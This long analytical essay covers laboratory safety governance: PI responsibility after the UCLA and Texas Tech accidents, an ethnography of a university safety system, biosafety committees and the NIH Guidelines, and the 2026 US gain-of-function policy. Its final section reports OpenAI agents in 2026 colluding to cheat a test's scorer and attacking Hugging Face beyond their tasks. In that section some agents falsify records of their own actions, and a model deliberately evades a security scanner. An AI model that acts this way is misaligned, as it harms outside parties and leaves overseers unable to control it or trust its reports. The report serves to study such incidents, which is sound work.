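The main argument for making the PI responsible is that the PI knows and controls the work. UCLA had more than 2,000 laboratories, so an inspector who spent one working day in each would need about nine years to visit them all. Harran visited his group's laboratories three or four times a day and could have insisted on lab coats at any time. At Texas Tech, the PI recognised the danger of 30 grams as soon as he heard the amount. DOE's Integrated Safety Management makes line managers responsible for the same reason.

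But DOE's line managers have managers of their own. The closest thing a professor has to a manager is the department chair, who is usually also a PI and may be reluctant to discipline a colleague. The Chemical Safety Board compared the departments at Texas Tech to "fiefdoms", in which professors did much as they liked. Some PIs there thought safety staff who reported violations to the chair were "building a case" against them.

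PIs also have a conflict of interest, because they need results. Universities hire them for their research, and a good research record is little evidence that they can train a beginner to handle dangerous chemicals. UCLA neither required PIs to take safety training nor checked whether they could supervise people safely.

The PI may also not know what is happening. Harran was in his office on the floor above when the fire started, and the Texas Tech students did not consult their PIs before scaling up. The students had to judge for themselves when a decision was important enough to raise, which is difficult for someone who doesn't yet recognise the danger.

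Punishing a PI after an accident does not make up for the lack of a supervisor. Most professors who tolerate missing lab coats will never have a fatal fire, so they can reasonably expect to escape punishment. Legal proceedings can also be slow, and Harran's lasted almost seven years. If a safety office could close a laboratory for a day over missing coats, the penalty would be much smaller but far more likely. PIs should therefore keep responsibility for planning and supervising experiments, but someone outside the group should have the power to stop the work.

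### The "Safe Science" recommendations

The US National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) examined why academic chemistry had these problems. The report found that students and postdoctoral researchers depend on the PI, which may discourage them from raising safety concerns. They also often work alone or at night, and hazard analysis was not a routine part of designing an experiment.

| Who should act | What the National Research Council recommended |
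|---|---|
| Presidents and other leaders | Show that safety is a core value, fund it, and have a plan for managing laboratory risks |
| Provosts | Consider safety culture in decisions on promotion, tenure and pay |
| Heads of research and department chairs | Choose research that the institution has the resources to do safely |
| Department chairs and PIs | Use teams to promote safety, work with safety staff, and add to basic training |
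| Researchers and PIs | Put a hazard analysis in the laboratory notebook before each experiment |
| Universities and national associations | Collect anonymous reports of accidents and near misses without punishing people |

The recommendation on tenure and pay would do the most to correct the PI's conflict of interest, because it would make careful supervision good for a professor's career. But if a provost measured supervision by counting accidents, professors would have the same reason to hide them that DOE's contractors have. A better measure would be how often a group reports a near miss and then fixes its cause.

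The notebook recommendation takes little effort to follow and would have made the Texas Tech students write down why they thought hexane would make 10 grams safe. Writing it down might not have changed their minds. To catch the mistake, a more experienced person would have had to read the analysis before they started, and PIs at Texas Tech did not consistently review notebooks.

None of the National Research Council's recommendations would give a safety office the power to stop an experiment. They relied mostly on leadership and culture, so a university whose leaders weren't interested could ignore them.

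### Practice since then

UCLA increased its inspections and in 2011 founded a centre to study which laboratory safety practices work (Daily Bruin (2011)). From 2012, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at many US universities formed their own safety teams, after the chemical company Dow looked for ways to improve academic safety from the bottom up. These teams can spread good habits between research groups, but their members still depend on their PIs.

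It is hard to measure how much practice has improved. The Chemical Safety Board had collected preliminary information on 120 university laboratory accidents since 2001, but there was no national reporting system. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* reports that underreporting remained a significant problem. It cites an American Chemical Society review that found three main contributors to accidents: poor risk assessment of new experiments, poor communication about hazards and limited oversight by PIs. All three were present at Texas Tech.

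Surveys give a more favourable picture. In an anonymous survey at one large research university, 85 percent of laboratory workers said they used standard operating procedures, including 91 percent of graduate students but only 69 percent of staff. Sangji was a staff member, and UCLA had offered its general safety orientation to graduate students but not to her. People who answer safety surveys may be more careful than average and may overstate how closely they follow procedures, as Harran did when he first described his group's practice.

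The federal rules have changed little in substance. In 2013 OSHA updated the nonbinding guidance attached to its laboratory standard to match newer advice from the National Research Council (Federal Register, 2013). In May 2025 the government renewed its approval of the standard's record-keeping requirements without changing them, according to OMB.report's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (29 CFR 1910.1450)*. A newer report from the American Chemical Society found that safety systems continue to fail despite decades of regulation, according to Gaulin's *New ACS Laboratory Safety Report Raises Expectations for Research and Academic Labs*.

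MIT's chemistry building closed in August 2026 after one person claimed they had made dimethylmercury, an extremely poisonous liquid, and might have been exposed to it (The Tech, *Building 18 closed after possible dimethylmercury contamination*, 2026). Safety staff and the fire department responded at about 9:30 p.m.

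## A university safety system observed from inside

From 2001 to 2007, the sociologist Susan Silbey and a team watched a US research university build a safety management system for its laboratories. They gave it the pseudonym Eastern University. Most other evidence on university safety comes from surveys, in which people describe their own habits, or from investigations after an accident. Silbey's team could compare the rules with what people did on an ordinary day.

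### The inspection and the study

Eastern had more than 500 laboratories and no record of a spill or toxic release when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it in 1999. In five days the inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations. Huising and Silbey report in *Governing the gap* that both Eastern and the EPA considered all but one of them minor. The serious failure was that nobody could show the inspectors who was responsible for what. People in some laboratories that had no accidents could not say what they did to prevent them.

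For 50 years, separate groups of specialists in radiation, biology, chemicals and other hazards had handled compliance and reported to the university once a year. To settle the case, Eastern promised to design a new system within five years and make it public. The system moved formal responsibility from the specialists to the scientists and their departments. New departmental coordinators inspected the laboratories twice a year and tried to persuade researchers to fix any problems.

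Some of Silbey's team sat in on the committees that designed the system, while others worked in laboratories and waited for the changes to arrive. Ruthanne Huising spent four months shadowing two groups of specialists five days a week, then returned several days a month over 22 months. She also conducted 61 interviews and recorded 95 informal conversations. Garry Gray had separately worked in a Canadian steel factory for five months to study safety there. He and Silbey later combined that material with interviews of 158 truck drivers and 281 people at universities.

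### Responsibility on paper

Eastern's settlement required it to describe the "potential consequences for departure from specified operating procedures". The first version took two pages, and few people argued about it. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) describes how university leaders, the university's attorney, safety staff and faculty then negotiated for hundreds of hours and produced a twelve-page version. Five of those pages listed everyone's duties, from the professor up to the senior administrators. The other main additions were qualifications, hedges and guiding principles, placed ahead of the penalties.

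Eastern had a chain of responsibility much like the one in DOE's Integrated Safety Management, but Huising and Silbey concluded that the system shielded professors from consequences. Eastern's leaders spent heavily on the system and cared about the university's environmental reputation, so a lack of commitment at the top does not explain this well. The leaders also wanted to protect academic freedom by judging each case separately, which made it hard to commit to the same penalty for everyone.

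Some of the gap between rules and practice arose because the rules were vague. One item on the inspection checklist was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", but the checklist didn't define appropriate storage or specify whether chemicals left out during a five-minute break counted as not in use. City rules required clear corridors, but Eastern's corridors held freezers, bicycles and even experiments, and city inspectors tolerated some of this. When a coordinator asked how much space had to be clear, a safety specialist replied that he judged each corridor individually. Scientists wanted a number because an inspector had recently made everyone leave a building until its corridors were clear enough, and an interruption like that can ruin an experiment.

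### What can go down the drain

The coordinators had the same difficulty when a researcher asked what could go down a laboratory sink. The specialists gave conflicting answers, so the coordinators pooled what they learned from scientists, maintenance staff and other universities. They also drew on one coordinator's spouse, who knew how much bleach it takes to decontaminate blood.

Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured down the drain. One coordinator called this belief "alchemy in the basement", but it had once been true of one building. Several buildings from the 1960s also had tanks of limestone chips, which neutralise acid. Later renovations removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who moved to a different building kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues. The specialists had based their advice to each laboratory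 on the plumbing but had not explained this, so scientists who moved had no way of knowing that the advice no longer applied.

The coordinators decided on a single rule. A sticker above the sinks now lists 11 categories of substances that may go down the drain, and everything else goes into bottles for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would produce unnecessary waste. They were probably right on both points. The coordinators accepted the extra waste because they expected more people to follow a simple rule, and they planned to make exceptions where a laboratory had suitable drains.

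Huising and Silbey call this approach "relational regulation". The coordinators used their contacts across the university to keep practice close to the rules, without expecting perfect compliance. They could do this partly because the EPA was going to return, and partly because they had few fixed duties and supervisors who mostly left them alone. An administrator looking for savings might well have cut their unscheduled time, especially since senior managers did not notice the collaboration and credited the results to the talent of individual coordinators. In the seventh year, the EPA found that Eastern still did not follow some rules perfectly but now had a way to discover and correct violations, and it lifted the settlement's requirements.

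### Two groups of specialists in the same laboratories

In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) compared Eastern's health physicists, who specialize in radiation safety, with its biosafety officers. The two groups had similar qualifications and formal powers, and 71 laboratories used both radioactive and biological materials, so their researchers dealt with both groups.

The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They reviewed research plans, read the scientific journals, trained researchers and inspected each laboratory once a year. Contractors and laboratory staff handled the waste and supplies. The health physicists did the same expert work but also collected the waste, delivered containers and checked floors and sinks for contamination at least every two weeks.

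On those visits, the health physicists learned things that were not in any research plan. One of them, who had worked at Eastern for 40 years, went more often to laboratories where people seemed tense, because a group close to publishing was more likely to make mistakes. The biosafety officers knew the science but not the daily work. One of them gave the wrong answer when a student asked how to discard a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material.

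The health physicists also did favours for researchers. They lent their own basement laboratory to a professor who was short of space, and their most senior member climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters because an outside contractor would have taken days. In return, the researchers told them about problems and put up with their rules.

Health physicists and biosafety officers both required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and researchers hated it. One researcher said it would mean getting up about 40 times a day, and that opening doors with chemicals in hand could cause a spill. A health physicist who found a door open listened to the complaints, agreed that the rule was annoying and asked people to follow it anyway. Over the next two days he kept putting his head round the door to wave. The biosafety officers reprimanded people at the annual inspection. Researchers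 complained to the coordinators, who found that no regulation required closed doors and had the biosafety rule abolished.

During the study, researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists' rules, and the health physicists settled all of them in the laboratory. Researchers also raised 13 complaints about the biosafety officers. Eleven of these reached managers, who took over much of the officers' work.

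Different hazards might explain part of this contrast, since a Geiger counter finds many spills in minutes and nothing equivalent exists for a virus. Huising replies that specialists at other universities divide the work in various ways, so the materials did not force either group's choice. More importantly, complaints are a poor measure of safety. The health physicists kept their door rule without anyone checking whether it was needed. The biosafety officers lost theirs because the law did not require it, but it may still have been useful.

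The health physicists' method also takes a lot of time. They oversaw well over 100 laboratories, so visiting each one every two weeks meant more than 2,600 visits a year. The biosafety officers oversaw well over 200 and would have needed to make twice as many visits.

### A needle in the wrong bin

On one visit, a health physicist found a contaminated hypodermic needle in a bag of ordinary rubbish, where it could have stabbed whoever emptied it. A researcher told him that they had been trained to do it this way and that the training was confusing. He listened for several minutes, then said that the laboratory would be retrained and would have to correct its own mistake. He left his telephone number, along with bags and a proper container so that the researchers could move the needles. A few days later he checked with the laboratory manager, and within a week his group had retrained everyone.

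The biosafety officers found similar faults at their annual inspections. Some laboratories had overflowing bins, and students were putting rubbish in empty ones. The officers issued formal warnings, but researchers still did not understand which needles went where. A junior officer suggested that the group collect the waste themselves to learn which laboratories needed help. A senior colleague thought this unnecessary because laboratories were supposed to register anyway. Angry researchers went to managers, who gave the job to the health physicists, along with more staff and money.

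The researcher with the needle was defensive at first but apologised, probably because the correction was private and came with help, unlike the director's accusations at Los Alamos in 2004. But the health physicist left no formal record, so the university would have had to rely on his group's memory to notice if several laboratories had misunderstood the same training. The EPA had objected to this kind of undocumented success in 1999.

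An inspector's report is also not enough if nobody follows up on it. According to *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022), nobody from UCLA's safety office followed up on the office's inspection of Patrick Harran's laboratories before the fatal fire.

### Threat, ally or obstacle

Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, asked why people in the same organisation respond so differently to the same regulator. They found three common views of the regulator. People who saw the regulator as a threat expected punishment and tried to look compliant. Those who saw an ally asked for advice, and those who saw an obstacle thought the regulator understood too little about the work to improve it.

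| Position at a university | Expertise | Autonomy | Contact with regulators | View of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | High | High | Low | Obstacle |
| Postdoctoral researchers | High | Medium to high | Low | Obstacle or threat |
| Graduate students | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Any of the three |
| Undergraduates | Low | Low | Low | Threat |
| Technicians | Low to high | Low | Low | Threat |
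| Safety staff | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Ally |
| Lawyers | Low to high | High | Low | Threat or obstacle |

Eastern's safety managers met the EPA's lawyers more often than the settlement required, asked them how other universities had solved similar problems and joked with them about arrogant professors. The university's own attorney rarely spoke to the EPA outside the twice-yearly reports and remained hostile until the end. Gray and Silbey attribute this difference in attitude partly to how often the managers and the attorney dealt with the agency. The attitudes may also have affected the amount of contact, since people who already trust a regulator have more reason to arrange a meeting.

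Gray and Silbey saw only good results from friendly contact, but they warn that the conditions for cooperation also make it easier for an organisation to win over its regulator. A health physicist who depends on a professor's goodwill might hesitate to report that professor.

### How researchers resist

The simplest form of resistance is to ignore the rule. Basbug and colleagues analysed safety inspection records from a large university and found a group of well-funded, high-status, tenured researchers whose violations persisted after inspectors reported them. Safety staff said in interviews that such researchers were less attentive to inspection reports and did less about them. Basbug and colleagues suggest that powerful people concentrate on their main goal and neglect whatever seems peripheral. It may also matter that nobody was likely to punish them. A reminder might help with neglect,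 but if the problem is a lack of punishment, someone has to be willing to impose a penalty.

Professors also delegate compliance to students and staff. This can work well if the deputy knows the experiments and can change them, but it works less well if the deputy is a student who depends on the professor. The professor may still be held responsible in court.

Other researchers dispute whether a rule makes sense in their laboratory, as they did over the doors. Safety staff should welcome this kind of resistance more than the others, because it is open and the researcher may be right. It becomes a problem when people contest a rule only because it is inconvenient. A professor once introduced a health physicist with new waste rules as someone who was there "to tell you about some bullshit".

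Complying on paper is harder to detect. In Gray's factory, managers had workers put machine guards back on and clean up oil before visitors came, and by the next day the guards were off again. One worker signed forms for safety training he had never received. At the university, people cleaned so frantically before inspections that they sometimes caused accidents. For instance, they poured chemicals that react with each other into one waste container, which produced noxious fumes and occasionally small explosions. Unannounced visits would make such preparation harder, and the health physicists came so often that there was little point in preparing.

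The specialists also resisted the new system by withholding much of what they knew from the manuals and checklists they helped write. One described the usual response to university reforms as "ignore it until it goes away".

Evans and Silbey (2022), in *Co-opting regulation*, found that scientists used rules selectively to keep control of their work. According to Basbug and colleagues' summary, scientists worried about ruined experiments and damaged trust between colleagues, as well as the legal concerns of injury and pollution. They followed the law strictly when all four were at risk and case by case when only some were, but made their own rules when only the experiment or trust was at risk. A safety officer may therefore do better by explaining how a precaution also protects the experiment, if it does.

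### How far the findings apply

Eastern was a favourable place to test a safety system because it had money, willing leaders and an outside regulator due to return. Other institutions are therefore likely to meet the same difficulties, but may find its successes harder to repeat. The fieldwork is strong evidence about how people behaved, but only weak evidence about whether anyone was safer. Huising found no difference between the two groups of specialists in accidents or failures recorded before the new system.

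The inspection records support the view that senior professors are the hardest to influence, though the explanation comes from interviews with safety staff, who see only one side of the dispute. Basbug and colleagues also point out that most academics comply with outside rules most of the time. The factory and trucking studies suggest that compliance for show also happens outside universities, but Gray and Silbey did not choose their sites at random and offer their explanation as a hypothesis. *Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey 2019) reports that biologists and chemists respond differently to regulation.

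Huising's comparison applies most clearly where researchers outrank the safety staff, as they did at Eastern. Huising and Silbey expect most organisations to have some people too valuable or too expert to control easily, such as executives and physicians. A leading researcher at an AI lab could well be such a person.

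## Institutional biosafety committees

A professor who wants to put a new gene into a dangerous virus must first get approval from an institutional biosafety committee, whereas nobody outside the research group at Texas Tech had to approve a 10-gram batch of explosive. Biologists themselves asked for controls on genetic engineering research before it had hurt anyone.

### From the moratorium to the NIH Guidelines

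In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They usually grew the combined DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene or a gene from a tumour virus might escape and spread among people.

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The group had no evidence that either kind had harmed anyone. As far as anyone knows, laboratories observed the moratorium.

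About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but kept a few experiments off limits. They wanted the work contained both by sealed rooms and cabinets and by the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into its Guidelines in 1976.

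The first version was strict because nobody had measured the risk. In experiments soon afterward, volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacterium, gave it to mice, and found that the modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began loosening the rules in the late 1970s, and it now exempts most work with K-12.

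NIH still loosens and tightens the Guidelines. In 2019 it streamlined its oversight of trials that put altered genes into people. NIH (2024) added containment requirements for gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. It advises committees to consider stricter containment until there are data to support less, the same approach the scientists at Asilomar took to gene splicing.

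### The committee and its approvals

A committee needs at least five members with the expertise to judge the research. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community. The rest are mostly scientists and safety staff from the same campus, who serve on it alongside their other work. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) noted that service on the committee counted toward promotion and tenure at many institutions.

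The PI makes the initial risk assessment, which NIH calls "ultimately a subjective process". If the work needs the committee's approval, the PI submits a registration that states the source of the DNA, what the inserted piece does, the organism that will receive it, the carrier that will deliver it, any foreign protein the organism will make, and the proposed containment.

The Guidelines sort experiments into six categories.

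| Who must agree before the work starts | Example |
|---|---|
| The NIH director and the committee, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need against it, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally |
| NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee | Copying the gene for botulinum toxin |
| The committee and any other regulator with authority | Putting altered genes into human volunteers |
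| The committee | Altering a microbe that causes human disease |
| Nobody, but the PI must notify the committee on starting | Creating altered mice that need only the lowest containment |
| Nobody | Most gene copying in *E. coli* K-12 |

Exempting harmless work from review saves the committee time, but it also means that the principal investigator (PI) usually decides first which category an experiment belongs in. A PI who wrongly considers an experiment exempt may never contact the committee. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure to register the work anyway.

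### Biosafety levels, and one experiment under review

NIH puts microbes into four risk groups according to the harm they do to healthy adults. There are also four biosafety levels, which describe the room, the equipment and the working practices. AI companies have modeled their own safety levels on these.

| Biosafety level | Microbes usually handled there | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Open bench, hand-washing, no food |
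| 2 | Cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable | Restricted access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that makes splashes or mist |
| 3 | Cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable, such as tuberculosis | Inward airflow, two sets of doors, all open work in a cabinet |
| 4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually untreatable, such as Ebola | Suits with their own air supply, or fully sealed cabinets |

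A microbe's risk group and the biosafety level for working with it often have the same number, but the committee also has to consider what people will do with the microbe. For example, a principal investigator might want to add the gene for a glowing protein to dengue virus, grow the virus in cells, then inject it into mice to see where it goes. Dengue is in Risk Group 2, so altering it needs the committee's approval.

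The committee begins by assuming that the added gene will work as it did in the jellyfish it came from. A glowing protein is unlikely to make the dengue virus more dangerous, so the work with cells can probably go ahead at level 2. The work with mice is riskier, because a mouse can bite and a worker could slip and inject themselves. NIH recommends a higher level for putting dengue into animals, so the committee might require level 3 practices only for the mouse work. It would also check the rooms, the staff's training and the plan for a needle injury.

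If the PI later wanted mosquitoes to feed on the infected mice, the committee would have to assess the risk again, but it would learn of the change only if the PI reported it or an inspector noticed. The sealed vial at Oak Ridge went unreviewed in the same way.

### Inactive committees and the infection at Texas A&M

For most of their history, committees worked almost entirely out of public view. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked committees across the country for their minutes. It found that some seldom or never met, and that others could not or would not produce minutes. The group was looking for failures, and an institution that didn't provide minutes may still have reviewed its experiments properly. But a committee that had never met can't have reviewed anything as a committee, so some institutions had no working system of committee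 review.

The group's requests also exposed the field's best-known reporting failure. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes recurring fever, after cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to the airborne bacteria. The bacterium was a "select agent", a microbe or toxin that the government controls because it could cause severe harm. Federal rules required the university to report the infection promptly, but it did not do so for more than a year, until the Sunshine Project was pressing for its records. The university had also failed to report blood tests suggesting that three workers had been exposed to Q fever, which is also caused by a select agent.

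The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted the university's select-agent research in 2007. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then by far the largest penalty under the federal select-agent programme.

The government could impose this penalty because select agents are regulated by law. The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding and cover altered genetic material. If the bacteria in the chamber were a natural strain, the Guidelines did not require the biosafety committee to review the experiment. The case is therefore better evidence about reporting than about committee review. An outsider with a right to see the university's records found what it had kept from its regulator.

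Very little evidence exists on whether committees prevent infections. Measuring their effect would require counts of accidents and of hours worked at many institutions, and no national system collects both. Minutes record that a committee met and what it asked for, but not whether the experiment would have harmed anyone without the committee's review.

### The conflict of interest in local review

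Most members of a committee work for the institution that will receive the grant. A member who delays a colleague's experiment may later need that colleague's vote. NIH forbids members to review projects in which they take part or have a direct financial interest, except to provide information. The rule does not remove the institution's interest in the work, or friendships and rivalries between departments. The two outside members help, but the institution chooses them, and on a committee of fifteen the others can outvote them.

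The defence of local review is mainly practical. Committee members know which freezer alarm is unreliable and which research group trains its students badly, while an official in Washington would not. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that hundreds of committees oversee research at universities, federal laboratories, companies and hospitals, and a national office that tried to review all their experiments would probably be slow or superficial. This is a good argument for routine projects, but it is weaker for an experiment that could start an epidemic, because people far from the campus would bear most of the harm and have no vote on the committee.

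Some institutions hire a company to run the committee. Clinics that test gene therapies often do this because they may run too few such trials to maintain their own committee. The company reviews many similar trials and can assess a new one quickly. However, the clinic pays for the review and can switch to another company if the first is slow or strict. The company's staff also lack much of the local knowledge that justifies local review, although the committee must still include members from the clinic's community.

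### Research without federal money

No general federal law on laboratory biosafety carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The select-agent rules are a partial exception. Apart from these rules, federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

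If an institution receives any NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, all its research of that kind must comply with the NIH Guidelines, whoever pays for it. NIH can respond to a breach in one laboratory by cutting off its funding for such research across the institution, or by requiring its own approval for every such project there. These penalties are a strong threat to a university, but they don't threaten a company that has never taken NIH money, which can follow the Guidelines voluntarily, in part, or not at all.

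Local governments can make the NIH Guidelines binding on laboratories that would otherwise be exempt. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this for everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city, including companies. Many biotechnology companies later settled there, so the rule evidently did not drive the industry away.

### Publishing minutes and replacing the Guidelines

Since June 2025, committees have had to post their meeting minutes on a public website, as NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explains. Inactive committees should now be much easier to spot than when the Sunshine Project had to write to each committee to find them. But members may become more guarded in what they record.

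NIH also plans to replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presented a draft replacement in August and invited comments until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for the fall, but NIH does not appear to have issued it by early December.

The draft covers natural microbes that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease). A committee would therefore review an experiment like the one at Texas A&M whether or not anyone had altered the bacteria. The draft would also bind any institution that receives NIH funding of any kind. Companies without NIH funding would still only be encouraged to comply.

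To free up time for the extra work, NIH would let one member or a small group approve lower-risk projects on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid. It would also drop genetically modified plants from the policy. Committees currently need NIH's approval to lower the containment for any project (NIH, 2026), but under the draft they could decide this themselves for Risk Group 2 microbes such as dengue. Most of these changes seem reasonable, because a full committee adds little when it reviews a familiar cell line for the hundredth time, but anyone who approves projects alone must be able to recognise an unusual one.

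The draft would also change the rules on reporting accidents. Institutions must currently tell NIH immediately about any overt exposure at level 2. Under the draft, they would report such an exposure only if they suspected an infection or the person needed treatment for that particular microbe beyond basic first aid. For serious incidents, NIH would want a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days. Institutions would have to post all their incident reports online, including those they did not have to send to NIH.

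Public posting gives a laboratory a reason to keep quiet about small mistakes, so NIH's draft proposes a separate, confidential channel. Institutions could report near misses to a new national centre, which would remove the names and study the data. NIH could not use these reports to take away funding unless the event had caused an infection or a release into the environment. US pilots already have similar protection. The channel would be most useful if individual researchers could use it, but the draft provides only for reports from institutions, whose managers may prefer not to send them.

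### The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to halt federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that officials had 120 days to carry out the replacement policy. That July, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments, according to Reason (2025). The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

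Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project has to meet two tests to fall under the ban. First, it must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
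- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

A project that only might produce one of these outcomes can still be funded, but a single national body must review it first. The PI must state in writing whether the research falls into either class, and the national body can audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. A PI who realises during an experiment that it may meet the definition must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report the problem can cost the PI or the institution up to five years of federal life-science funding.

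Review by a national body takes decisions about the most dangerous experiments away from the PI's colleagues, which answers much of the objection to local review. The university still sets up a panel of at least five experts to work through the risks with the PI, and the national body then makes a recommendation to the funder.

The wording is hard to apply. Suppose the PI with the dengue virus wanted to adapt it to grow better in ordinary mice. That would change its range of hosts, which is on the list. A virus adapted to mice is often less suited to people, so most virologists would probably say that the experiment does not meet the second test. But the PI has to sign a statement saying so, and being wrong could be ruinous, so many would choose a different experiment.

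Scientists who disagree about the research share this complaint. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter control, as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers often breed drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a tuberculosis drug works, which may explain why officials flagged so many tuberculosis projects.

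The ban does not cover everyone, and the government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take further legislation. A university can apparently still do the work with private money if it reports the project each year. Purely computational research also remains legal and fundable unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. Such research can even produce designs for new agents, though the rules apply once someone proposes to build one.

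Officials were supposed to set up the national body by mid-October 2026 and issue guidance to universities by mid-November. No guidance appears to have come out by early December. NIH had said the suspended work would stay on hold until its own requirements were ready.

### Was the precaution at Asilomar worth it?

Nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of gene splicing that worried Berg and his colleagues. This is weak evidence that their precautions prevented one, because later experiments suggest that most of the work was never very dangerous. Asilomar is better evidence that a field can start with strict precautions without delaying research for long, since the moratorium lasted less than a year and the strictest rules eased within a few years.

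The rules hindered some research. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take the work to a military laboratory in England to find strict enough containment. The company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead, a method subject to looser rules, and succeeded first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it.

The scientists also had advantages that other fields may lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many depended on the same funder, so a voluntary halt and then a funding condition could cover most of them. The scientists could also test the hazard at almost no risk to people, because they could learn a good deal about human viruses by studying a mouse virus in a sealed laboratory.

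That last advantage is missing for some gain-of-function research. To find out whether a mutation makes a bird flu virus spread between mammals, someone may have to make the mutant and expose animals to it, and the government now refuses to pay for that. If the ban is too broad, evidence of that will be hard to collect. Under the NIH Guidelines, a researcher who can show that a strain has lost its ability to cause disease can ask for lower containment. The July policy has no comparable procedure for individual experiments on the banned list, although the White House must review the whole policy at least every four years.

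## OpenAI in 2026: safety controls at an AI lab after incidents

OpenAI already had rules for containing its models in 2026, but it rebuilt them only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. By contrast, the biologists at Asilomar agreed on containment rules before gene splicing had hurt anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It reduced the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities, so safety depended more on containment. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Some had impossible tasks because the test's designers had missed that the flaw could not be exploited.

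*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many were looking for a general way to cheat the program that scored the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale in the records the investigators saw.

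Together the agents achieved things none could have managed alone, often because some risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had relied on keeping the agents apart, much as Los Alamos relied on the spacing between plutonium rods. In both cases, the danger came from parts that were tolerable separately but could suddenly interact.

OpenAI had a warning before the attack. The shared service became unstable and went down on 4 July, and OpenAI began handling this as a security incident the next day, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The test runs that led to the attack started on 7 July. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff understood by then, but a DOE contractor who found that a nuclear facility's safety analysis might be wrong would have had to make the facility safe and evaluate the problem before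 lifting any restrictions.

### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI had already paused internal use of a new model that summer. In July, it said the model had deliberately got around a security scanner while doing long tasks for staff. Each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring to look at whole sequences of actions.

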